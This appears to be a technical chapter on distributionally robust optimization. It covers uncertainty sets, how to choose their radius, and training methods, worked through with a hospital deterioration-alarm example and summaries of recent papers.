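minimum over λ ≥ 0 of λr + (1/n) Σᵢ maximum over z of [ℓ(z) − λ‖z − zᵢ‖]

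The inner maximum looks for the most damaging replacement for each record, at a price of λ per unit of distance. If the loss never changes by more than K per unit, K is a Lipschitz constant. At a price of K, no move is worth its cost, so the formula gives

worst expected loss ≤ average loss + Kr

Kuhn and colleagues prove that this bound is exact when the loss is convex, cases can lie anywhere in space, and K is the smallest valid constant. With K = 2 and r = 0.05, the bound for the ten losses is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.30.

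Here every record can keep its weight of 10%. If the loss has a slope of 2 around all ten records, moving each of them by 0.05 raises every loss by 0.1 and the average to 0.30. Moving only the last record, by 0.5, raises its loss from 0.8 to 1.8 and has the same effect on the average. Many losses are flat where a model predicts well, so small moves may have no effect on some records. For such losses, Kuhn and colleagues construct a sequence of distributions in which a smaller and smaller share of the probability moves further and further. For example, 1% of cases might move by 5 units, or 0.1% by 50. The expected loss approaches the bound but usually doesn't reach it.

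If one unit is a standard deviation, no real patient is 50 units away. Developers can restrict the ball to physically possible cases, or use the 2-Wasserstein distance, which is the square root of the average squared distance moved. With this distance, moving a share q of the probability by a distance d uses d√q of the radius r. When the loss has a constant slope K, the expected loss rises by Kqd, which is at most Kr√q. This bound is largest when q = 1, so the worst case moves every patient by r, which is much more realistic than moving a few patients very far.

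The two kinds of movement also combine. If developers minimise the CVaR over the worst fifth instead of the average, all the movement can be concentrated in that fifth. Under the conditions for the exact bound, the penalty then rises fivefold, from 0.1 to 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, and the worst case is 0.65 + 0.5 = 1.15.

Wasserstein balls also miss some shifts. A small radius covers the new thermometers but may exclude a ward with many more B patients. If typical A and B patients are 5 units apart, raising B's share from 10% to 50% means moving 40% of the probability by about 5 units, a Wasserstein distance of about 2. A chi-squared ball includes the same ward at a radius of 0.89, however different the two groups are. Neither radius measures how likely the shift is, and choosing the radius is a separate problem.

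### Norm penalties and adversarial training

For a linear model, the Lipschitz constant depends on the coefficients, so guarding against shifts within a Wasserstein ball amounts to penalising the size of the coefficients. In logistic regression, the loss has a slope of at most 1 in the model's score, so if inputs can move but outcomes cannot, the penalty is r times a norm of the coefficients. Kuhn and colleagues report that the bound is exact in this case and for many other linear models.

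The norm depends on how developers measure distance between patients. Suppose the model has two coefficients, 1.2 and 1.6, and the radius is again 0.05.

| Distance between two patients | Size of the coefficients | Worst expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance | √(1.2² + 1.6²) = 2.0 | 0.30 |
| Largest change in either reading | 1.2 + 1.6 = 2.8 | 0.34 |
| Sum of the changes in both readings | larger of 1.2 and 1.6 = 1.6 | 0.28 |

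The second row gives the penalty of the lasso, a popular method that sets many coefficients to zero. A developer who already uses a norm penalty is therefore protecting the model against the distributions in some Wasserstein ball, perhaps without having considered whether its distances make sense. A one-unit change in body temperature matters far more than a one-unit change in pulse, so how the developer scales the inputs affects safety.

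Adversarial training, a closely related method, trains a model on inputs that an algorithm has altered slightly to cause errors, such as images with changes too small for people to notice. If every record may move by up to r, the worst expected loss is the average of each record's highest loss within that distance. This is the worst case over an ∞-Wasserstein ball, which limits the largest movement instead of the average movement. Suppose the loss is flat around the four zero-loss records and has a slope of 2 around the other six. With r = 0.05, the ∞-Wasserstein worst case is 0.26, because only six losses can rise. The 1-Wasserstein worst case is still 0.30, because those six records can move farther than 0.05 if the other four stay in place.

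### Moment sets

Sometimes developers have only summary figures, such as a mean and variance. A moment set contains every distribution that matches those figures. Kuhn and colleagues trace DRO back to Herbert Scarf, who used such a set in 1958 for a newsvendor who knew only the mean and variance of demand.

If we know only that the ten losses are never negative and average 0.2, Markov's inequality implies that at most 0.2/0.8 = 25% of cases can have a loss of 0.8 or more. The worst distribution gives 25% of cases a loss of exactly 0.8 and the rest a loss of zero, whereas only 10% of the actual records reach 0.8. The dual problem is to find the straight line with the lowest average that never falls below a function equal to 1 for losses of at least 0.8 and 0 otherwise. That line is ℓ/0.8, and its average is 0.25. If the variance is also known, a quadratic curve replaces the line.

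The worst distributions tend to have odd shapes. Suppose patients' pulses average 80 beats per minute with a standard deviation of 10. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 25% of patients can have a pulse 20 or more beats from the average, compared with about 5% under a normal distribution. To reach 25%, one patient in eight must have a pulse of exactly 60, one in eight a pulse of exactly 100, and everyone else a pulse of exactly 80.

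More data about the mean and variance doesn't rule out such distributions, because very different distributions can share both. A fixed mean also excludes a shift in which every patient's pulse rises by five beats per minute. Delage and Ye's version, which Kuhn and colleagues describe, allows for such shifts by letting the mean vary within an ellipsoid. It also puts an upper limit on the spread. Constraining third or higher moments would rule out more shapes, but generally makes the problem NP-hard.

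### Mixtures of named groups

Group DRO uses only the groups that developers have named. With P₁ to Pₘ for the distributions of cases within m groups, the set contains every mixture

Q = w₁P₁ + … + wₘPₘ, where the shares w are at least zero and add up to 1

As in the hospital example, the worst mixture consists entirely of the group with the highest average loss. Suppose three of the ten records belong to group B, with losses of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8. They average 0.4, while the seven group A records average 0.11. The worst mixture gives each B record a weight of one third, even the one with a loss of 0.1, and gives the A records no weight, even the one with a loss of 0.5. If developers know that B will never exceed half of all cases, the worst expected loss drops from 0.4 to 0.26.

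This set is easy to explain to a hospital, and it contains no strange distributions as long as each group's records represent it well. It offers no protection against changes within a group. If B covers everyone over 70 and the new ward admits mostly people over 90, the mixture still uses the original age distribution within B. The set also gives no separate protection to groups that nobody named.

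### Moving only the inputs or only the outcomes

Developers can represent covariate shift, in which only the distribution of inputs changes, by weighting each record by the ratio of its input's frequency after the shift to its frequency before. In *Safe Distributionally Robust Feature Selection under Covariate Shift*, Hanada, Akahane and colleagues (2026) let each weight vary between 1 − δ and 1 + δ, with the weights summing to the number of records. For a fixed model, the worst weights are 1 + δ for the half of the records with the highest losses and 1 − δ for the rest. With δ = 0.5, the worst case for the ten losses is 0.29.

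Hanada and colleagues use the set to choose sensors for a product. The developer has to choose them before release, but each user later fits a model to local conditions. The method discards a sensor only if it can prove that no weights in the set would lead to a model that uses it. It may keep some sensors that nobody needs, but within the assumed range of shifts, it never discards one that an optimal model would use.

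Weights on records do not always represent a change in the inputs alone. Two patients with identical readings can have different outcomes, and a covariate shift must increase the weight of both by the same factor. Suppose the record with a loss of 0.8 has the same readings as one with no loss. The two must share any extra weight, so together they count as two records with a loss of 0.4, and the CVaR over the worst fifth falls from 0.65 to 0.45. When every patient's readings are unique, the data contain no matching records whose weights must be equal. The worst-case weights can then fall on patients who were merely unlucky, which makes the set more pessimistic than one limited to real covariate shifts.

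For a shift in the outcomes alone, developers keep the inputs fixed and let the probability of each outcome vary. Suppose the probability that a patient deteriorates can rise or fall by up to δ at every input, without passing 0 or 1. With L₁ for the loss if the patient deteriorates and L₀ for the loss otherwise, the worst change favours whichever outcome the model predicts less well, and

worst expected loss = expected loss + δ × the average of |L₁ − L₀|

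Under the usual logarithmic loss, a wrong prediction loses 2.2 more than a right one when made with 90% confidence, and 0.4 more when made with 60%. If the outcome probabilities can change by up to δ = 0.05, this adds 0.11 to the worst-case loss of the confident prediction and 0.02 to that of the cautious one. Guarding against changed outcomes therefore makes a model less confident. If the probabilities could change without limit, the safest prediction would be 50% for everyone.

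Real shifts often change both. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* describes an American online retailer that predicted which new customers would not buy again within a year. It trained models on people who first bought between January and September 2012. In October 2012 it launched a "buy one, get two free" offer, whereas no earlier promotion had exceeded 20% off. For customers who joined after the offer, AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random customer who won't buy again above one who will, fell from 0.729 to 0.676 for a neural network and from 0.736 to 0.686 for a decision-tree-based model.

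Before the campaign, customers who received large discounts by email were more likely to leave, but afterwards they were less likely to. This reversal was found by comparing how two separately trained models used the same input, so it doesn't establish why customers behaved differently. Still, a set of shifts in which only the inputs change would have excluded the reversal, and reweighting the old records could not have produced customers who had seen the new offer.

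### When a set is too general

A general set contains more shifts, but its worst case may be one that could never happen. In the hospital example, raising group B's share from 10% to 20% is a shift with a chi-squared divergence of 0.056, and it raises Model 1's error rate from 5.6% to 7.2%. The worst distribution in a chi-squared ball of that radius raises the error rate to 13.3% by making the patients whom the model gets wrong 2.4 times as common, whichever group they belong to. No change in admissions would select patients by whether the model had made a mistake.

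The general set also leads to a different choice of model. When each error counts as 1 and each correct answer as 0, the worst case over a divergence ball depends only on the average error rate and never falls as that rate rises. Model 2's average is 7.3%, and its worst case over the same ball is 16.0%. The hospital would choose Model 1, as it would under ERM, even if it wanted to protect group B. Other losses can rank the models differently, but they don't specify which groups matter.

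Developers can use domain knowledge to narrow the set. In a Wasserstein ball, they can give changes in readings from unreliable sensors little weight in the distance, and rule out changes to a patient's blood group. They can also weight changes to inputs and outcomes separately, or exclude combinations of readings that the human body cannot produce. These restrictions remove implausible cases, but a wrong one removes shifts that might occur.

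Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes*, use the loss itself to narrow the set of distributions, because a distribution affects the choice of a model only through the expected losses it produces. Their set contains the distributions under which no allowed decision has an expected loss more than ε above its average on the data, with a limit on how spread out the cases may be. The ε needed to cover sampling error shrinks at roughly 1/√n for n data points, however many inputs there are, whereas the standard radius for a Wasserstein ball shrinks more slowly the more inputs there are.

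This precision can leave little room to prepare for a different population. By definition, the robust objective is never more than ε above the average loss on the data. So if the data themselves satisfy the limit on spread, the chosen model's average loss on them is within ε of the best. A small ε suits developers who worry about having too few records from the right population, but a different population might raise the expected loss by much more than ε.

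### Combining several data sources

A second source of data can narrow the uncertainty set without stronger assumptions about its shape. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Şen, Selvi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small community hospital that has few records of its own but can use those of a large academic medical centre. The centre's patients are different, so simply adding its records would be misleading. Şen and colleagues instead build an uncertainty set around each source and keep only the distributions that belong to every set.

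In the earlier hospital example, suppose local records suggest that group B will make up 10% to 40% of patients, and regional figures suggest 5% to 20%. If both ranges are right, the share lies between 10% and 20%, and Model 1 has the lower worst error rate, as it did under the earlier limit of 20%. A single range that covers both would run from 5% to 40%, and Model 2 would then have the lower worst error rate, at 8.2% compared with 10.4% for Model 1.

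Each data source can have its own set of distributions, chosen to suit the defects in its data. Şen and colleagues suggest an ∞-Wasserstein ball for measurements with a known maximum error, a total variation ball for data containing some records that don't belong, and a 2-Wasserstein ball for data from a shifted population. If a source supplies only summary statistics, those statistics define a moment set.

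The worst case over the overlap is hard to compute. Known exact methods for Wasserstein balls consider every combination of one record from each source, so 1,000 local records and 10,000 from the medical centre produce 10 million combinations. With many sources and many inputs, even checking whether the sets overlap is NP-hard. Şen and colleagues instead compute an upper limit on the worst expected loss. They split the loss into one part for each source and restrict how the parts can depend on the data, which leaves a separate, manageable problem for each set. The limit is exact in some special cases, such as quadratic losses with 2-Wasserstein balls around normal distributions. They prove that it is at least as tight as the limits from several ways of merging the sources into one set.

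In one experiment, a classifier was trained on noisy summary statistics and histograms. The method roughly halved the gap to the best achievable performance, compared with training on a single source's set. It also extends to neural networks, but there it only guarantees a solution that small adjustments cannot noticeably improve.

The overlap contains the true distribution only if every set does. If each of five sets has a 95% chance of containing it, the chance that all five do could be as low as 75%. An empty overlap shows that some assumption is wrong, but a small overlap can exclude the true distribution without any sign of error. The method also assumes that all the sources describe one target population. A developer whose model must work at both the community hospital and the medical centre needs the mixtures of group DRO instead, with each hospital as a group.

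## Deciding how large a shift to guard against

The radius of an uncertainty set can cover sampling error and changes in the population. Sampling error is the chance difference between the training records and the population that produced them. It tends to fall as developers collect more records, so a radius that covers it should shrink too. But if a hospital opens a new ward, more records from the old wards do not make that change any smaller, so a radius that covers it must not shrink as records accumulate. Developers who take their radius from a formula for sampling error may therefore have almost no protection against new conditions.

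### Sampling error in many dimensions

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, treated a Wasserstein ball as a confidence set. For n independent records of d numbers each, they gave a radius at which the ball around the records contains the true distribution with probability at least 1 − β:

r = [log(c₁/β) / (c₂n)]^(1/max(2, d))

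The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on d and on how rare extreme values are. The formula applies once n is large enough to make r at most 1, and d = 2 needs a slightly different version. If the ball contains the true distribution, the worst expected loss over the ball is an upper limit on the expected loss in use, and developers can calculate it from the training records alone.

The trouble is the exponent. Without the constants, the radius shrinks as follows.

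| Numbers per record | 10,000 records | 1,000,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 0.83 | 0.76 |

In ten dimensions, halving the radius takes 1,024 times as many records. The space is so large that most new patients are far from the nearest old one, however many records the hospital has. For a loss with a slope of 2, a radius of 0.40 can raise the expected loss by as much as 0.80, while a radius of 0.01 can raise it by at most 0.02.

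KL balls offer no way out, because if patients' readings are continuous, no KL ball around the records contains the true distribution.

### Why a smaller radius can be enough

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) notes that the slow rate is essentially the best possible for covering the true distribution, but that the upper limit on the loss can hold without such coverage. Two distributions are close in Wasserstein distance only if every function with a limited slope has a similar average under both. Developers need the limit to hold only for the losses of their own models, a much smaller set of functions.

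*Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gao, 2020) describes two earlier results with a radius of order 1/√n for n records, or about 0.01 for 10,000 records. One, by Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues, covers linear models. The other, by Blanchet and colleagues, requires only that the ball contain a distribution with the same best model as the true one, but it holds only as n goes to infinity. Gao proved a guarantee for finite samples and general losses, with a remaining error of order 1/n.

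*Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models* (Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick, 2023) removed the leftover error for smooth losses when all possible cases lie in a bounded, convex region. *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (Le and Malick, 2024) dropped the smoothness and convexity conditions, so its theorem also covers most neural networks. The theorem still requires the region to be bounded and the class of models to have limited complexity.

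Their theorem also requires the critical radius to be positive. For each model in the class, we can calculate the average distance from a case to the nearest input where the model's loss is highest. The critical radius is the smallest of these averages. If the allowed shift exceeds this radius, the opponent can move every case to the worst input for at least one model, and that model's worst-case loss no longer depends on the data.

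Developers cannot choose a radius from the 1/√n rate alone. In Le and Malick's theorem, the rate is multiplied by a constant more than 48 times the product of the highest possible loss and a measure of complexity. That measure grows with the square root of the number of parameters. Suppose the highest loss is 1 and the complexity of a network with a million parameters is 1,000. With 10,000 records, the theorem then requires a radius above 480. If the radius is measured in standard deviations, no two patients are that far apart. Le and Malick acknowledge that their constants could be sharper and that developers still lack efficient ways to select the radius.

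Knowing how the inputs arise can also help. In *Designing Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Structural Causal Optimal Transport* (2025), the rate no longer depends on the number of inputs if developers know the causal structure and can trace the inputs back to independent disturbances. A wrong causal diagram would invalidate the guarantee.

### One radius for both purposes

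Azizian and colleagues' guarantee can cover sampling error and a change of conditions together. Let r₀ be the part needed for sampling error, which shrinks as 1/√n. With high probability, the worst-case loss at radius r is an upper limit on the expected loss under every distribution whose distance s from the true one satisfies

s² ≤ r(r − r₀)

The distance here is a version of the 2-Wasserstein distance, and r must stay below about half the critical radius. To cover a shift of 0.5 when r₀ is 0.1, developers need a radius of 0.55. With a hundred times as many records, r₀ falls to 0.01 and the radius to 0.505. Even with unlimited data, the radius would still be 0.5.

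### Error bounds when conditions change

The guarantee limits the loss but does not show whether a larger radius leads to a better model after the shift. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao, Xu and Zhan) addresses that question by comparing bounds on regret under the target distribution for models trained with ERM, DRO and robust satisficing. Let D be the 1-Wasserstein distance between the source and target distributions, and K the steepest slope of any allowed model's loss. The bounds differ in two terms.

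| Method | Effect of the shift | Price of robustness |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | K × D | none |
| DRO with radius r | K × (D − r), or 0 if r is at least D | the most that a shift of size r could add to the expected loss of the best source model |
| Robust satisficing | k × D, where k is at most K | ε, the extra training loss that developers accept |

All three bounds also contain the lowest attainable risk under the source distribution minus the lowest under the target. This difference is negative if the target cases are harder to predict, and the choice of method doesn't affect it. The remaining term is statistical error, which shrinks as 1/√n and doesn't depend on the radius. The proofs assume that cases and losses are bounded.

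Suppose K = 2 and D = 0.5. The shift term is 1.0 for ERM, 0.6 for DRO with a radius of 0.2, and zero for DRO with a radius of 0.5. The price of robustness rises with the radius r, to at most K × r. If it reaches that maximum, DRO's two terms add up to 1.0 at every radius up to 0.5, and to more at larger radii.

DRO's bound is lower than ERM's when the best source model has a flatter loss than the steepest allowed model. If the best source model's loss has a slope of 1, a radius of 0.5 adds at most 0.5 to DRO's bound, and the total is also at most 0.5. But with plentiful data, ERM selects nearly the same model, whose loss can also rise by at most 0.5. The bounds therefore show how the radius affects the loss, but they don't prove that DRO performs better than ERM.

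### Robust satisficing

Robust satisficing has no radius. Developers instead state an acceptable expected loss τ, equal to the lowest average training loss plus a tolerance ε. The method finds the model with the smallest k such that, for every distribution Q,

expected loss under Q ≤ τ + k × (distance from Q to the training data)

The number k measures how fragile the model is. Suppose the model with the lowest training loss has an average loss of 0.20 and a k of 2, and a second model has a higher average loss of 0.25 but a k of only 1.2. For a shift of 0.5, the limit on the loss is 1.20 for the first model and 0.85 for the second. For shifts smaller than about 0.06, the first model has the lower limit.

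Li and colleagues give an example in which the loss is |1 − xz|, where z describes the case and developers choose x between 0 and 1. In every training case, z = 1. ERM and DRO with any radius below 1 both give x = 1, while robust satisficing with ε = 0.6 gives x = 0.4.

| z in use | Loss of ERM and DRO | Loss of robust satisficing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.2 |
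| 3 | 2 | 0.2 |

The sacrifice is worthwhile if z rises far enough, but not if z stays near 1 or falls to 0.5, so the decision depends on what developers know about the shift.

### Knowing the size or the direction

Li and colleagues consider the case where developers know the size of the shift but not its direction. They set DRO's radius to that size and robust satisficing's τ to the ERM model's worst loss over the same ball. The comparison favours DRO because the two methods give up almost the same performance for robustness, but DRO's shift term is zero while that of robust satisficing is k × D.

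Developers may know the direction of a shift but have to guess its size. Their guess defines a specific target distribution. DRO's radius is then the distance to that distribution, and τ is the ERM model's expected loss under it. Robust satisficing usually gives up less performance for robustness, because DRO also guards against shifts of the same size in every other direction. Robust satisficing also has the smaller shift term if the guessed distance is at most 1 − k/K of the true one, or 40% when K = 2 and k = 1.2. If the guess is correct or too large, DRO's shift term is zero and the bounds don't show which method is better.

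The known direction of shift may also be the worst one for the best source model. In that case, DRO guards against the right distributions and does better in the comparison unless the guessed shift size is far too small.

Li and colleagues tested these predictions on a newsvendor problem with two products. Each unsold item costs 1, and each missed sale costs 3 for the first product and 5 for the second. They simulated normally distributed demand with a mean of 50 for each product and shifted only the means. They also restricted DRO's uncertainty set to shifts in the means. With an unrestricted 1-Wasserstein ball, DRO would have produced the same order as ERM at every radius, because the penalty K × r is the same for every order in this problem.

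When the methods were given only the size of the shift, DRO generally had lower losses than robust satisficing across shifts in 500 random directions. Robust satisficing did worse than ERM overall, and its losses grew with the size of the shift. DRO's advantage over ERM came mainly from ordering more of the second product, which helped when demand for that product rose but could hurt when demand for the first rose instead.

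The next simulations gave the methods the correct direction of the shift and guesses of its size that ranged from one third to four times the true size. When demand rose mainly for the second product, both robust methods could beat ERM if the guess was far too small, and robust satisficing could also beat DRO. DRO did better than robust satisficing when the guess was too large. When demand rose mainly for the first product, the methods could still protect the wrong product despite having the correct direction. Robust satisficing deteriorated quickly as the guess grew, and DRO also became worse than ERM at large guesses.

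In Li and colleagues' larger study, ten shops order stock before they know demand. Once they know it, they can move stock between shops or place emergency orders at 30 per unit. Average demand was 20 per shop in training and rose in use, with a true shift of 4 across all ten shops combined. The researchers varied the guessed size of the shift and set the price of an early order at 5, 10 or 20.

Robust methods generally cost less than ERM when the guessed shift was too small, because they ordered more stock early and needed fewer emergency orders. Robust satisficing was cheapest when the guess was far too small, but at large guesses it could cost more than ERM. DRO cost much more than both when early orders cost 5, because it ordered far more than the shops needed. When early orders cost 20, DRO ordered less and could beat robust satisficing. The choice of method therefore depended on the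 price of early orders as well as the information about the shift.

### Why ordinary validation picks too small a radius

Many developers choose a radius by setting aside some training records, training a model at each candidate radius and keeping the one with the lowest loss on the records set aside. Those records come from the training distribution, so D is zero. In Li and colleagues' bound, DRO's shift term is then zero at every radius, while the penalty for robustness rises with the radius. Validation therefore measures how much guarding against a shift adds to the loss, but not how much it would help if a shift occurred.

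Suppose the hospital trains its alarm with a small radius to get Model 1 and with a larger radius to get Model 2. Model 1 makes fewer errors on validation records with the usual 10% from group B, so the hospital keeps the small radius, even though Model 2 would do better in a ward where half the patients belong to B. A larger validation set with the same mix would only make the hospital more confident in its choice.

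Ordinary validation can still find a radius that reduces overfitting. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn simulated investments in ten assets, using 30, 300 or 3,000 past returns. As the radius grew, the loss on new data from the same distribution first fell and then rose.

The radius with the lowest loss did not always give a reliable upper limit on that loss. The radius was therefore also chosen by resampling the records with replacement, which leaves out about a third of them each time. Developers can measure how often the loss on the left-out records exceeds the limit, then take the smallest radius that keeps this rate acceptable. This makes the limit more reliable for the original population but still doesn't prepare the model for a different population.

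Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, object to judging robust models by average loss alone. DRO may not improve average loss, and any improvement is likely to be small. Its benefit is lower sensitivity to errors in the assumed distribution, so developers should measure that sensitivity too. Gotoh and colleagues also criticise choosing a 95% confidence level in advance, because that number is not necessarily related to how well the resulting model performs.

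### Setting the radius from past changes

Past changes are a better guide to the size of future ones than validation loss is. A hospital could proceed as follows:

1. Collect examples of the kind of change it expects, such as differences between hospitals or between consecutive years.
2. Measure each with the same distance that defines the uncertainty set.
3. Set a provisional radius at the largest past change, or at a high percentile if there are many.
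4. Train models at several radii around this value, and plot each model's average loss against its worst-case loss.
5. Choose a radius and record the reason.

The measured distances include sampling error. Even two random halves of one year's records differ, and with ten inputs the distance between them can be large. If the halves are 0.4 apart and consecutive years are 0.5 apart, most of the apparent yearly change may be noise. The hospital may get a clearer answer from a simpler measure, such as the share of patients in each group or the change in a few average readings. The uncertainty set would then need to use the same measure.

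A short history also limits what the hospital can promise. If the next yearly change comes from the same process as the previous nine, it has a 10% chance of being the largest of the ten. Nine changes are too few to estimate a 99th percentile, and a new kind of change may be larger than any of them. The hospital can add a margin, but it has to choose the size by judgement.

With a long series, developers can let the radius vary with circumstances. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) describes a system that predicts a high percentile of its own forecast errors and uses it as the radius. For the 90th percentile, the training penalty is 0.9 times the gap when the radius is smaller than the error and 0.1 times the gap when it is larger. Forecast errors include the ordinary randomness of single outcomes, so they don't directly measure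 how far a population has shifted.

All the models in the fourth step's plot need to be tested on the same fixed set of shifts. If each model were tested only on the shifts it had been trained for, the one with the smallest radius would have the easiest test. In an invented example, a model multiplies one input by a single number. The best multiplier is 1 for group A and 3 for group B, and the loss is the squared error. The input has mean zero and variance 1, and there is no noise. Group B makes up 10% of the training records, and the test allows group B's share to be anything up to 50%.

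| Highest share of B in training objective | Multiplier | Average loss at 10% B | Worst-case loss up to 50% B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (same as ERM) | 1.2 | 0.36 | 1.64 |
| 20% | 1.4 | 0.40 | 1.36 |
| 30% | 1.6 | 0.52 | 1.16 |
| 40% | 1.8 | 0.72 | 1.04 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Preparing for a 20% share instead of 10% raises the average loss by 0.04 and lowers the worst-case loss by 0.28. Going from 40% to 50% raises the average loss by 0.28 and lowers the worst-case loss by 0.04. A hospital whose past shares never exceeded 25% might reasonably prepare for 30%. If a 50% share is realistic and the harm would be severe, it might prepare for 50%. The curve shows the trade-off for each choice but not how likely the shift is.

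Gotoh and colleagues plot average loss against worst-case sensitivity, which is how fast the worst-case loss starts to rise as the radius grows from zero. They show that DRO models trained with small radii lie close to the best possible trade-off between the two. If even the best trade-off raises average loss too much, they suggest changing the system. In their stock-control example, a contract that lets a shop return unsold goods directly reduces the shop's sensitivity. Similarly, the hospital might collect more records from group B or give that group its own model.

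*Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) instead uses records from the new population to adjust the predicted distribution at the centre of the uncertainty set. The radius then has to cover only the error in that adjustment and the error from representing the distribution with a finite number of scenarios, both of which shrink as developers add data and scenarios. The hospital can move the centre to account for a change it has measured and keep the radius for changes it has not yet seen.

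The hospital should record the past changes and distance measure it used to choose the radius, any margin it added, and the increase in average loss it accepted. It should also record what measurement would lead it to reconsider the radius. For example, if the radius was based on group B making up at most 30% of patients, the hospital should reconsider it after finding a ward where that share is 35%.

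## Training the model, and why large networks can cancel the effect

After choosing an uncertainty set and its radius, developers have to find the model with the lowest worst-case loss. The worst distribution depends on the model, so changing the model can change which distribution is worst. Developers can solve this exactly for simple models, but they use approximate methods for neural networks. The resulting networks can have a very low worst-case loss on the training records, yet on new cases from the worst group they can do no better than networks trained with ERM.

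### Exact solutions for linear models

The dual formulas replace the maximum over distributions with a minimum over one or two extra numbers. Developers can then minimise over those numbers and the model's coefficients together. Take a linear model with coefficients b whose loss is the absolute error. To minimise the CVaR over the worst fraction β of n records, a solver looks for the values of b, a and s₁ to sₙ that minimise

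a + (s₁ + … + sₙ) / (βn)

where each sᵢ must be at least 0, at least b·xᵢ − yᵢ − a, and at least yᵢ − b·xᵢ − a. At the solution, sᵢ is the amount by which record i's loss exceeds the threshold a. The objective and the limits are all linear, so this is a linear program, and standard software can find its best solution. For the hospital's 10,000 records it has 30,000 limits.

Other uncertainty sets lead to other convex programs. *Doubly Robust Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization* notes that support vector machines and the square-root lasso can be written exactly as DRO problems, so developers who use these methods don't need a special solver.

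Decision trees are harder because a small change to a tree can move many records to a different branch at once. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) explains that duality cannot remove the inner problem for trees. One method instead finds the best tree for a short list of shifts, searches for the shift that hurts this tree most, adds it to the list and repeats.

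### Learning from small batches

Developers train neural networks by stochastic gradient descent, which uses a few random records at a time to decide how to adjust the parameters. This works for CVaR because its dual is an average over records. With one record per step, the method is:

1. Draw a random record and compute its loss.
2. If the loss is above the threshold a, adjust the model to reduce it, with the step multiplied by 1/β, and raise a by 1/β − 1 units.
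3. If the loss is below a, leave the model alone and lower a by one unit.

When β = 0.2, the threshold rises by four units each time a record's loss exceeds it and falls by one otherwise, so it settles where one record in five exceeds it. When β = 0.01, the model updates on only one record in 100, and each update is 100 times the usual size, which makes training erratic.

The dual for a chi-squared ball divides by a second unknown, λ, which makes the steps unstable. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, note that Namkoong and Duchi could not get this approach to converge in practice. Levy and colleagues instead compute the worst-case weights within each small batch and use them for one training step.

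Batch estimates of the worst case are too low on average. The dual form of CVaR minimises a formula over a threshold, and minimising it separately for each batch gives an average no higher than using one threshold for all batches. For the ten losses in the earlier example, the CVaR over the worst fifth is 0.65. Random batches of five, drawn with replacement, give 0.53 on average, and batches of ten give 0.58.

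Levy and colleagues proved that for CVaR this error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√(βn), where n is now the batch size. When they trained linear classifiers on images, the error was negligible even with batches of about ten, and their methods needed 9 to 36 times fewer gradient calculations than methods that use every record at each step. They also designed an estimator that nearly removes the error, but it fluctuated so much that ordinary batches worked better. A very small β still requires larger batches. For example, a batch of ten is too small to represent the worst 1% of losses, because the single worst record is already 10% of the batch.

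Some faster methods for convex problems are impractical for deep learning. *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs* (2025) gives the example of methods that store a table with a row for every record and a column for every parameter. With 10,000 records and a million parameters, the table would hold ten billion numbers.

For Wasserstein balls, the difficulty is finding the most damaging replacement for each record. *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Constrained Optimization* (Villuendas, Besançon and Malick, 2026) replaces this search with random sampling. The method makes several slightly altered copies of a record and gives more weight to those whose loss is high after subtracting a penalty for the distance moved. The weighted average changes smoothly with the model, so gradient methods can minimise it. However, if a record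 contains many numbers, random copies may need a lot of memory and can easily miss the most damaging direction.

### Group DRO's alternating updates

Group DRO gives each named group a weight and alternates between two updates. One raises the weights of groups with high losses, and the other adjusts the model to reduce the weighted loss. It is the same kind of game as the regret algorithm described earlier, but with raw losses in place of regrets. If gₖ is the weight of group k and Rₖ is the model's current average loss on that group, then

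new gₖ = gₖ exp(νRₖ) / (the sum of gⱼ exp(νRⱼ) over all groups j)

The number ν sets how fast the weights change. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) give this form in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*.

In the hospital example, suppose the weights start at the training shares, 90% for group A and 10% for group B, and ν = 5. For simplicity, suppose each model update picks the candidate with the lower weighted error. The first pick is Model 1, which has errors of 4% in A and 20% in B. The first weight update then multiplies A's weight by exp(0.2) = 1.22 and B's by exp(1) = 2.72, and rescales them to add up to 1.

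| | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weighted error, Model 1 | Weighted error, Model 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90.0% | 10.0% | 5.6% | 7.3% | Model 1 |
| After step 1 | 80.2% | 19.8% | 7.2% | 7.6% | Model 1 |
| After step 2 | 64.5% | 35.5% | 9.7% | 8.1% | Model 2 |

B's weight passes 23% in the second step, so the choice switches to Model 2. B is still the worse group under Model 2, so its weight keeps rising, but more slowly because the gap is now only three percentage points.

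Training adjusts a real network slightly at each step instead of switching between finished models. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduces an algorithm that works this way. An earlier algorithm put all the emphasis on the group with the highest loss at each step, which sometimes made training unstable. Shifting the emphasis gradually avoids this and takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training. For convex losses, the paper proves that the error shrinks as 1/√T over T steps. The bound also grows in proportion to the number of groups, so ten times as many groups can need about 100 times as many steps.

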